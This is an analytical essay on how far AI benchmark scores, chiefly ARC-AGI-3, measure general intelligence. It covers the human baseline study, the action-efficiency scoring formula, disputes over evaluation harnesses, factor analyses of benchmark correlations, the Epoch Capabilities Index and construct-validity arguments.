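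The group figure is still worth reporting. If nobody could solve a puzzle, it might be broken or ambiguous, and a machine's failure on it would mean little. ARC Prize also defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so even a skill that only a few people can acquire counts. But very few individuals would meet that standard.

### The human study for ARC-AGI-3

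ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people, while the paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts. ARC Prize tested the participants in person at a centre in San Francisco. They varied in age, education, income and occupation, and were not selected for any special skill. Nobody told them the test had anything to do with AI.

Each session lasted 90 minutes, and people tried about nine games on average. They received about $130 for taking part and another $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, though they could restart the current level. After 20 minutes on a game, the staff prompted them to finish, and after 30 minutes the game ended.

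About ten people tried each candidate game. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level, and otherwise revised or dropped it. This selection rule guarantees the result "Humans solve 100%", which means that each game in the final benchmark had at least two solvers. The result doesn't show that any one person solved all the games or that most people solved most of them.

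ARC Prize published results for the 25 public games. Some of them appear here, with the totals:

| Game | Plays | Complete solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| s5i5 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

One game, lp85, accounts for 54 of the 342 plays. Giving every game equal weight raises the average from 42% to 45%.

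These figures probably understate what people could have done. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, far below the limit, so many people seem to have given up early. They had little financial reason to persist, since the payment for taking part was much larger than the bonus for solving a game. ARC Prize excluded a small number of people who made little effort, but others may have been only moderately motivated.

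It is also unclear whether the 42% applies to the private games that determine official scores. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the private ones for both people and machines, but ARC Prize's later testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 likens ARC Prize's headline comparison, 100% for humans and under 1% for AI, to "p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The user objects that ARC Prize assigns people 100% by definition, without analysing how many of them solve each game or what the average person scores. This is a fair criticism of the headline, though ARC Prize has published enough data for anyone to calculate the public solution rates. The accusation of p-hacking goes too far, because ARC Prize states its selection rule openly and has a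 legitimate reason to remove games that people can't solve.

### The action-efficiency score

The AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 are not percentages of games solved. They measure how many actions a machine needed compared with people, which ARC Prize calls Relative Human Action Efficiency. An action is a move that the player submits to the game, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. The score for one level is:

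S = [min(1.15, h / a)]²

- h is the human baseline, the number of actions a typical successful player took. ARC Prize ranks everyone who completed the level and takes the middle person, or the slower of the two middle people if the number is even.
- a is the number of actions the machine took.
- "min" means the smaller of the two numbers, so a machine gets only limited credit for beating the baseline.

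A level the machine doesn't complete scores zero. The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number. The benchmark score is the plain average of the game scores.

Suppose a game has three levels and a machine completes them all:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | Machine actions | h / a | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
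| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

- With squaring: (1 × 0.25 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 6 = 50%
- Without squaring: (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 6 = about 67%

The machine solved the whole game in both cases. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise systems that try moves at random until something works. The weights reduce the value of the easy first levels, which a machine may complete by luck.

A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed. If the machine finished only levels 1 and 2, it could score at most (1 + 2) / 6, or 50%, however few actions it used.

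At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten players, and a level score could not exceed 1, as The Decoder reported in March 2026. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* uses the middle player as the baseline and caps level scores at 1.15. ARC Prize changed the baseline because an early lucky choice could decide who came second. It raised the cap so that one poor level would not pull a very efficient player's score below 100%.

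ARC Prize estimated that the changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point, but the effect on a single level can be much larger. If five people complete a level in 10, 12, 20, 30 and 40 actions, the old baseline is 12 and the new one is 20. A machine that takes 20 actions would have scored (12 / 20)², or 36%, under the old rule and now scores 100%.

ARC Prize's descriptions of the current rule differ slightly on the maximum level score. The formula in the paper caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, so a level score can reach about 132%. The paper's text and ARC Prize's online documentation both give the maximum as 115%. If the machine in the example had taken only 10 actions on level 2, its game score would be about 61% under the formula and 55% under a 115% maximum.

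The baseline also includes only people who completed the level. In the game bp35, only two of 14 players finished, so the baseline for the last level comes from those two. The baseline therefore reflects typical successful players, who are harder to beat than typical members of the public.

OpenAI estimated from the published records of human play that the average tester would score 48% under this rule. The estimate is plausible because testers completed 42% of the public games and the rule gives partial credit for unfinished ones, though OpenAI has an interest in making its models compare well with people.

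To save money, ARC Prize stops a machine that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This may lower scores more than ARC Prize suggests, because if stopping ends the game, as the paper's wording implies, the machine can't play later levels either. ARC Prize considers the effect negligible because a level completed that slowly would earn at most (1/5)², or 4%.

Suppose a machine matches people on the first two levels of a five-level game and gets stuck on the third. If ARC Prize stops it there, it scores 3/15, or 20%. If it were allowed to continue, and it solved level 3 in six times as many actions as people took and matched them on the last two levels, it would score about 81%. People had a time limit but no limit on actions.

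### Whether thinking should count as effort

The score counts moves in the game but not the computation between them. A machine could simulate thousands of moves, submit only the best one, and appear more efficient than a person who tried three moves to see their effects.

*ARC-AGI-3* measures efficiency by counting actions. It calls this choice "opinionated" and acknowledges that efficiency could also include time, computing power and risk, but argues that actions allow a direct comparison between people and machines. Actions also measure how much of a game a player had to see before understanding it. This fits Chollet's definition of intelligence, which penalises a system for the experience it needs and not for the computation it performs. However, the count covers only experience during the game and leaves out everything a model learned in training.

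In one near-perfect run, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected machines to need more exploration than people, even in games the machines solved.

Human testers' incentives may explain part of Astra's lead. ARC Prize paid them for solving games, not for using fewer actions, and pressing a key to see what happens takes a person much less effort than working out the result in advance. The models did not know how ARC Prize would score them either, but they may be more inclined to think before each move.

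Astra's advantage over people disappears when they are compared by cost. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. If people solve private games as often as public ones, this pay comes to about $35 per solved game, about a tenth of Astra's cost per game.

ARC Prize also estimates that a player's brain uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute session. This is a poor match for Astra's cost, because OpenAI's prices have to cover hardware and staff as well as electricity. Prices can also fall without any change in the model, so cost is more useful for deciding whether to use a model than for judging its intelligence. The best solution is to report actions and cost separately, as ARC Prize does.

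### Which software should surround the model

At launch, ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. Chollet's reason was that ordinary people can solve the games without instructions or tools, so a general intelligence should not need special help.

ARC Prize already knew that special help could make a large difference to a model's score. Each picture of a game contains 4,096 cells, so a record of past moves soon exceeds what a model can read at once. A team at Duke University built a harness that let the model write Python code to search that record. With it, the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35.

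ARC Prize took the failure on BP35 as a sign that such strategies don't carry over to unfamiliar games. But half of the human players solved TR87 and only one in seven solved BP35, so BP35 may simply be harder.

The argument intensified in July 2026, when OpenAI blamed two features of the official harness for GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most 42 pictures of the game at one character per cell.

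OpenAI changed two settings. "Retained reasoning" kept the model's earlier thoughts, and "compaction" summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that these settings are fair because it trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in its products.

The widely quoted rise from 7.8% to 38.3% mixes two sets of games:

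| System | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

For the same reason, Sol's 38.3% does not show that it beat Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that a short testing window allowed tests at only one level of reasoning effort on ARC-AGI-3, so Opus 5 might have scored differently at its maximum effort.

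According to The Decoder, Chollet responded that he rules out harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general-purpose settings that a company did not develop for the benchmark and offers to all its customers. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

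This distinction is sensible but can be hard to apply. NVIDIA claims that its AVO agent system raised Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, and describes AVO as a general-purpose architecture. To judge whether the result meets Chollet's standard, someone would have to check how much of AVO its developers adapted to these games. A company could also improve a general-purpose setting because doing so helps on a famous benchmark, then offer that setting to everyone.

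By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives all models the same minimal interface and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing memory, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra in both at six levels of reasoning effort (costs are rounded to the nearest $100):

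| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

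Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort level in both, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) and were about 3.7 times as fast.

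Constantin also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. In the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. But the article's title overstates the harness's role. Sol scored 38.3% with similar memory features, so those features alone don't produce a near-perfect score.

ARC Prize tests each setting only once, so we can't tell whether chance explains oddities in the table, such as the low score at low effort in the Standard harness. The 62.7% and 99.9% are each the best of six results. All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, so anyone comparing Astra with another model should check whether that model had the same budget.

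The case for a common harness is that it keeps conditions equal when testers compare models. If each company chose its own software, a difference in scores could come from the software, and a small developer without elaborate memory features would be at a disadvantage. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with the minimal interface.

The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because human players remembered what they were thinking a moment earlier. They did not have to write down every useful thought before pressing a key and then work from the notes. A harness that discards a model's reasoning gives the model a handicap that no human player had. Letting a model write and run programs also makes the comparison less fair, because human players had no such tools. When ARC Prize tested Astra in a harness that allowed this, it said the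 results reflected the model and its tools together.

### Why a score can mean something different for a machine

Even under matched conditions, a test can measure different abilities in people and machines. Asking someone to listen to ten digits and repeat them backwards tests how much they can hold in mind. A language model that still has the digits in its input can refer back to them, so the task mainly tests whether it can copy a list in reverse, and a perfect score is less impressive than it would be from a person.

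When psychologists compare groups of people, they check whether the test has "measurement invariance", meaning that people with the same ability have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. If one group finds the instructions confusing, its members will score lower than equally able people in the other group. Measurement invariance is especially hard to check between people and machines, because the tester needs some independent way to identify a person and a machine with the same ability.

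Failures are as hard to interpret as successes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. A nervous student may fail an exam on material she knows. Similarly, a language model may perform below its competence because of the wording of a prompt, the way software splits text into tokens, or a limit on the length of its input or answer.

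A false-belief test checks whether someone understands that another person can believe something untrue. A model not trained to follow instructions may be marked wrong because it does not reply in the required format. But it may still assign a higher probability to the correct ending of the test's story than to the incorrect one, which is some evidence that it has this ability.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), use "auxiliary oversight" to mean the assumption that a model's failure always shows a lack of ability. They discuss two ways to test grammar: asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical, and comparing the probabilities it assigns to nearly identical sentences, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". The first method also requires the model to answer questions about language, so a model could fail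 it and pass the second.

This reasoning can become an excuse, because someone can blame almost any failure on the format. An evaluator should therefore name the suspected obstacle, remove it without helping with the solution, and see whether the score rises. OpenAI did roughly this with Sol. It suspected memory loss, restored the memory and saw the score nearly triple. The new score of 38.3% was still below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester, which suggests that memory was not Sol's only problem.

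The Duke result is harder to interpret. ARC Prize concludes from the 97.1% score that neither seeing the game nor using the interface was holding models back. But the harness let Opus 4.6 use code to extract information from past pictures, which may have helped it get around those difficulties. The researchers' strategy may also have supplied some of the reasoning. To separate these explanations, a tester could convert the pictures into accurate lists of objects and positions, with no advice about how to play, and measure how much the score improved.

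The disagreement over Astra is partly about what counts as an obstacle. If deciding what to remember is part of intelligence, the 62.7% score reflects a real weakness, because the model could write notes and often failed to keep what it needed. If the memory system is more like a pair of glasses, an aid that lets the model use an ability it already has, the 99.9% score is the better estimate. Intelligence tests for people measure memory, which supports the first view, but they never erase a person's thoughts between questions.

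Testers could learn more by giving people the machine's conditions. They could show each game as rows of symbols instead of a coloured picture, and have several people take turns, each making one move and passing written notes to the next. If people who can normally solve the games failed under these conditions, the Standard harness would be testing note-taking as well as the ability to learn a new game.

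## Checking the score against other measures

A test with new tasks, no shortcuts and fair conditions may still measure something narrower than general intelligence. To find out, the tester has to compare the score with results from outside the test. The score should correlate with other tests of general ability (convergent evidence), correlate less with measures of anything else (discriminant evidence) and predict how models do on tasks not used to build the test (predictive evidence).

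Discriminant evidence shows that a score is unrelated to things it shouldn't depend on. This evidence is hard to collect for general intelligence, which is supposed to help with nearly every mental task, so testers have to look at factors such as practice with the test's format. If models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 correlated more strongly with the number of similar games in their training than with scores on any other test of reasoning, the benchmark would mainly measure practice.

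### How factor analysis works

Most of this evidence starts with correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relation. Suppose a tester gives four tests to a large number of models and finds these correlations:

| | Puzzles | Algebra | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
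| Algebra | | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Coding | | | 1 | 0.42 |
| Reading | | | | 1 |

Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could produce such a table. One factor is enough here. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. The loadings are 0.9 for puzzles, 0.8 for algebra, 0.7 for coding and 0.6 for reading. If the factor is all that the tests have in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Puzzles and algebra should therefore correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and they do. The other five pairs also match the products of their loadings. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for puzzles and 36% for reading. The average for the four tests is 57.5%.

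If puzzles and algebra correlated at 0.7, coding and reading also correlated at 0.7, and every other pair correlated at 0.1, the tester would need two factors to reproduce the table of correlations.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the others, and proposed a single factor, general intelligence or *g*, to explain this. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between tests of human ability at 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences in people's scores.

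A general factor describes how test-takers differ from one another, not how able they are, so a group of very weak models could have a strong general factor. Finding one also doesn't establish what causes it. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability if each test draws on many small, unrelated abilities and the tests share some of them.

### The general factor among language models

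Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in language models. For the final version of their study, they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face in March 2024. Many were slight variations on one another, so they removed near-duplicates, which left 591 models. They then compared these models on 12 tests of mathematics, knowledge, reading and reasoning, most of them from MMLU.

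Every pair of tests had a positive correlation, and the average was 0.73. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the differences in scores, more than it usually does in people. This is partly because the tests were more alike than those in a human battery. All of them used text, and none tested spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Many were also very long, which makes scores more reliable and so raises correlations. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than the average in people.

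The detailed results fit the theory of human abilities less well. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one, but found only a combined factor for knowledge and reading. They had classed HellaSwag and an elementary mathematics test as tests of fluid reasoning. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short scene. HellaSwag scores correlated at only 0.45 with the mathematics test but at 0.95 with Winogrande, a sentence-completion test, which they had classed as a reading test. By the usual standards of convergent and discriminant evidence, HellaSwag looks much more like a reading test than a test of fluid reasoning.

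Ilić and Gignac ask whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning skill that comes from training on similar material. Gignac has argued elsewhere that an intelligence test needs novel tasks, and language models may have been trained on a lot of material similar to these tasks. The psychologist Douglas Detterman raised a similar doubt in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He proposed that experts on human intelligence write a set of IQ tests for computers. At the harder of two levels, the computer would have to organise the information itself, without data or algorithms supplied for the test.

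Ilić and Gignac leave the question open and call their factor "artificial general ability" instead of intelligence. Correlations among these 12 tests could not have settled it, because a model would probably do better on all of them whether it had memorised more of the internet or was better at reasoning.

### Other ways to get the same pattern

Models differ greatly in size, and size alone could make their scores on different tests rise together. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) describes a thesis in which Ryan Kearns adjusted a large set of scores for scale. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so scale explained some of the pattern but not most of it.

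Release date can have a similar effect, because newer models tend to be better at everything their developers work on. Suppose four old models score 20 or 30 on each of two tests, in every possible combination, and four new ones score 70 or 80 in the same way. The correlation between the tests is zero within each generation but 0.96 across all eight models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings of models. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The small difference suggests categories matter little, but Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to show higher correlations. Its data for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, to Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test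 would rank those two the same way.

Developers often make new models by retraining or merging existing ones, so 100 leaderboard entries may contain far fewer than 100 independent pieces of evidence. Ilić and Gignac got similar results with 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, which makes it unlikely that obvious copies produced their factor. But even after near-duplicates are removed, the remaining models aren't independent, because separate companies train on much of the same text.

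A larger or newer model may score higher on every test because it is more able in general, and in that case adjusting for size or date removes part of what the tester wants to measure. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two possible explanations for why abilities improve together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

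Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI found one large component that accounted for about half the variation in its data, and a second that was barely distinguishable from noise. The second mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Claude models were relatively good at operating computers and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits what Anthropic was thought to be working on. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world. An unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for would give better evidence, but outsiders can't easily tell what would be unusual to a model.

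### One capability or many

Zhu asked whether benchmarks based on paid work measure anything that ordinary academic benchmarks don't. Zhu used data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers with a single harness. On 6 July 2026 its leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Zhu's main results use the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 chosen benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as handling banking requests, and the other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

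Zhu used the structural test to check whether the four work benchmarks form a factor of their own. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu compared the real scores with a same-sized table of random numbers. The largest component in the real data accounted for 79% of the variation, far more than chance would produce. The second accounted for under 8%, less than the roughly 13% it can reach in random data. Zhu therefore kept only one factor, both before and after adjusting the scores for release date, so the work benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

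The predictive test had a different result. Zhu hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. Three factors drawn from those 11 explained 80.8% of the differences between models, compared with 77.1% for their plain average. The gain was small, but its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

The two results are compatible because the tests have different standards. With only 96 configurations, a second ability has to be quite strong to stand out from random noise, but a weaker one can still improve a prediction. The predictive result suggests that a plain average loses some useful information, but it does not show that work benchmarks measure something special. The three factors also improved predictions for most of the other benchmarks, and when Zhu hid one work benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors.

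Even this gain depends on the method. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which add up weighted scores, but worse than the average with two methods based on decision trees. The linear methods made the most accurate predictions. Zhu wrote down the hypotheses about an hour before capturing the data, but the plan didn't say which method would count. Accuracy is a good reason to prefer the linear result, but it is a reason chosen after the results were known.

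Release date also mattered, accounting for about half of the differences between models on the main factor. When Zhu adjusted for it, that factor's share of what the benchmarks had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The confidence interval for this change runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33, so we can't tell from these data how much of the general factor is just progress over time.

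Other researchers have counted the factors differently. Zhu cites one study that found three and another that found eight. The *ADELE technical blog* treats such conflicts as a sign that the field lacks a diverse enough set of tests, which psychologists took decades to develop for people.

### Putting every benchmark on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes a single general capability and estimates it for each model. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. In simplified form:

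Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI value.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals D should score 50%.
- s is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Suppose model A has taken only an easy benchmark and scored 62%, and model B has taken only a hard one and scored 18%. A third model scored 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the third model's results put the hard benchmark's difficulty 20 points above the easy one's. Model A's capability is then 5 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty, and model B's is 15 points below the hard one's, so the two models have the same capability.

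The index drew on 41 benchmarks in June 2026, and a model needs results on at least four to get a score. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scores have no meaning in isolation, but researchers can use them to track progress over periods long enough for any single benchmark to saturate. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling on a different kind of measure, METR's time horizon.

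The index assumes that general capability is one thing, so it can't prove that it is. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calls this assumption over-simplified. A good fit to the data gives the assumption some support, though release dates and shared training could also produce that fit. A highly specialised model may get a low value despite being excellent in its own field. If developers train for the benchmarks in the index, their models' values will be too high.

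Comparisons between people and machines are also hard to fit on a single scale. On GPQA, a system based on GPT-4 did slightly better than skilled non-experts, so the two would be rated about equally capable. But on the ConceptARC puzzles, people scored more than three times as high as GPT-4. The two studies tested different people, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise in ECI from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that a measure of capability may rank models correctly without showing how far apart they are. The spacing of ECI values depends partly on the S-shaped curve in the formula. A different curve could keep the ranking but change the gaps, which matters for judging whether progress is speeding up.

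Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and individual benchmarks, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. These correlations are partly circular because each benchmark helped determine the index. Someone could still validate ARC-AGI or any other benchmark against the index, but should first recalculate the index without that benchmark.

### Whether a capability needs a network of relations

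In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that correlations like these help define a capability as well as support claims about it. On this view, which comes from Cronbach and Meehl, "reasoning" gets its meaning from its place in a network of other abilities and tasks. Researchers should specify this network before they build the benchmark. For example, they might propose that reasoning consists of tasks such as continuing sequences and solving logic problems, that it correlates with working memory, and that it is unrelated to emotional intelligence. They would then write tests for the tasks, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check whether the score correlates as predicted.

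Freiesleben prefers the network approach to Borsboom's view that a construct must exist and cause the scores, because nobody has found anything inside a language model that clearly corresponds to reasoning in general. The approach is also more practical for machines than for people, since researchers can easily run another benchmark on the same models, while psychologists can rarely give the same volunteers dozens of long tests.

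When the correlations don't match the network, researchers have to decide whether the test or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since the methods for building benchmarks are still immature. That is sensible, but it risks protecting a theory of human abilities from evidence that machines are different. Freiesleben's example of a mismatch, a model with very high reasoning scores and very low working-memory scores, is weak because one such model is compatible with a strong correlation across many models. Most pairs of AI benchmarks correlate strongly, so it will be harder to find abilities that don't correlate with reasoning than ones that do. Researchers would probably need to compare models of similar age and size to find them.

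Freiesleben mainly criticizes the approach of Messick and Kane, in which a tester states an inference and gathers evidence for each step. He objects that this approach gives testers much guidance on justifying conclusions and little on what "reasoning" means. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, replies that many inferences don't need a theory of reasoning. A law firm that wants to know whether lawyers catch an AI tool's mistakes can study that directly. Good evidence that the underlying model can reason would not answer the firm's question, because the tool adds search software and the lawyers add their own checks. Companies once cited the design of their legal research tools to advertise them as free of invented answers, but a later evaluation found such answers in more than 17% of queries.

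Reynolds also warns that evidence for different steps may not be independent. If two benchmarks share questions, or two models share an ancestor, a second positive result adds less evidence than it seems to.

Reynolds is right about decisions to use a particular tool. But someone who claims that a benchmark measures general intelligence also needs to say what general intelligence should and shouldn't be related to. Reynolds accepts that such claims need further support, and Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network. A benchmark maker could state the inference in Kane's way and use a network to test the step from the score to the construct. For ARC-AGI, one prediction from the network might be that models with higher scores learn an unfamiliar programming language from fewer examples, even when the models are equally good at languages they already know.

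### Whether ARC-AGI gave early warning of breakthroughs

When ARC Prize launched the third version of its benchmark in March 2026, it said that earlier versions had "predicted and tracked" major breakthroughs, from reasoning models to coding agents. Prediction requires a statement or signal before the breakthrough, not just a score that rises when it happens, and the announcement gives no dated forecasts.

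There is a good case that ARC-AGI-1 tracks progress in reasoning models, because scores on it jumped when o3 arrived in December 2024. But OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had already done strikingly well on GPQA three months earlier.

Whether ARC-AGI-2 scores matched the progress of coding agents depends on which date counts as the breakthrough. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025 with Claude 3.7, which scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2 a month later. By the end of that year, Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% and coding agents were far more capable. Supporters of the benchmark can date the breakthrough to the end of the year and call this a success, but critics can call it a miss by pointing to Claude Code's release.

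A fair count would also include less favourable cases. Many people would call GPT-4 a breakthrough, but ARC-AGI-1 scores gave little sign of one. ARC Prize could reasonably answer that GPT-4 lacked the kind of ability the benchmark was designed to detect, but it would then have to define that ability without referring to the scores. Cognizant's small puzzle-solving model, which did well on ARC-AGI-1 without any wider ability, would count as a false alarm.

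Two successes would be weak evidence even if both were clear. Suppose a benchmark's top score jumps in six of 12 quarters, and breakthroughs occur in two of the 12. If the jumps were unrelated to the breakthroughs, there would still be about a 23% chance (6/12 × 5/11) that both breakthroughs fell in quarters with a jump.

A better test of the claim would follow rules that ARC Prize or an independent group published in advance:

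1. Each prediction names an event, a deadline and a probability. An example is a 70% chance that, within six months of a model passing 50% on the next version, some model will complete a specified week-long software project unaided.
2. The outcomes come from tasks unlike the benchmark's own, and someone outside ARC Prize judges them.
3. The group publishes every prediction and counts the false alarms and the breakthroughs that the benchmark missed, as well as the successes.
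4. A rival forecaster predicts the same events using only release dates and the ECI, recalculated without ARC-AGI.

Major breakthroughs are rare, so this could take many years, but comparing individual models would produce evidence sooner. A tester could take 30 unrelated models released within a few months of one another, record their scores on ARC-AGI-3, and later measure how well they do a new kind of work. If, for models not used to fit the prediction, the recalculated index explained 50% of the differences in performance and adding the ARC-AGI-3 score raised this to 65%, the benchmark would be measuring something useful that the others miss. A rise to 51% would suggest that it adds almost nothing.

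## Deciding what a high score shows

GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% on the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who concludes from this that Astra is generally intelligent is making four inferences:

1. Astra would do about as well on other games that the same designers built to the same rules.
2. It does well because it has a particular ability, such as working out how an unfamiliar environment behaves.
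3. That ability also works in other domains, such as repairing software or planning a journey.
4. Success across those domains amounts to general intelligence.

The evidence for the first inference is good, at least in the harness that preserved Astra's reasoning. Astra could not have scored 99.9% there without finishing every game. But 55 games is a small sample, and a system that failed 5% of such games would still finish all 55 about 6% of the time. The evidence for the later inferences is weaker. ARC Prize's account of Astra's notes supports the second but gives no figures. The third needs transfer tests, and the fourth depends on the definition of general intelligence.

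Reynolds explains why joining together separate studies, one for each inference, can fail even when every study is sound.

### Why sound links can make an unsound chain

Reynolds gives an example from legal research. Suppose one study finds that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant documents, and another finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. Both findings could be true even if a fifth of the finished memos were defective because the tool had missed a court decision that settled the question. Both studies concern "legal work", but neither would have detected this problem, because the first never tested whether the model could search for documents and the second counted only invented citations.

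To catch this kind of gap, Reynolds compares the end of one study with the start of the next on five points: the system, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Chollet's 2019 argument that puzzle scores predict wider success has such a gap if applied to Astra, because its evidence comes from people. To close the gap, a researcher would have to show that puzzle scores predict wider performance among models.

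A chain can also fail when the studies match on all five points. Suppose researchers give the same 1,000 requests to a weak system and a strong one. The weak system produces 90 defective drafts and the strong one produces 10. Lawyers catch 90 of the 100 defects. Applying that 90% rate to each system suggests that one defect will remain in the strong system's finished memos and nine in the weak system's. But the weak system's defects may all be invented citations, which are easy to spot, while the strong system's are all missing cases. If the lawyers catch every invented citation and no missing cases, ten defects will remain in the strong system's memos and none in the weak system's.

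The same thing could happen with ARC-AGI-3. Among models that have never practised on grid games, a high score might predict success at repairing software. A model that has practised on thousands of such games could get the same score for a different reason, and its score might not predict that success.

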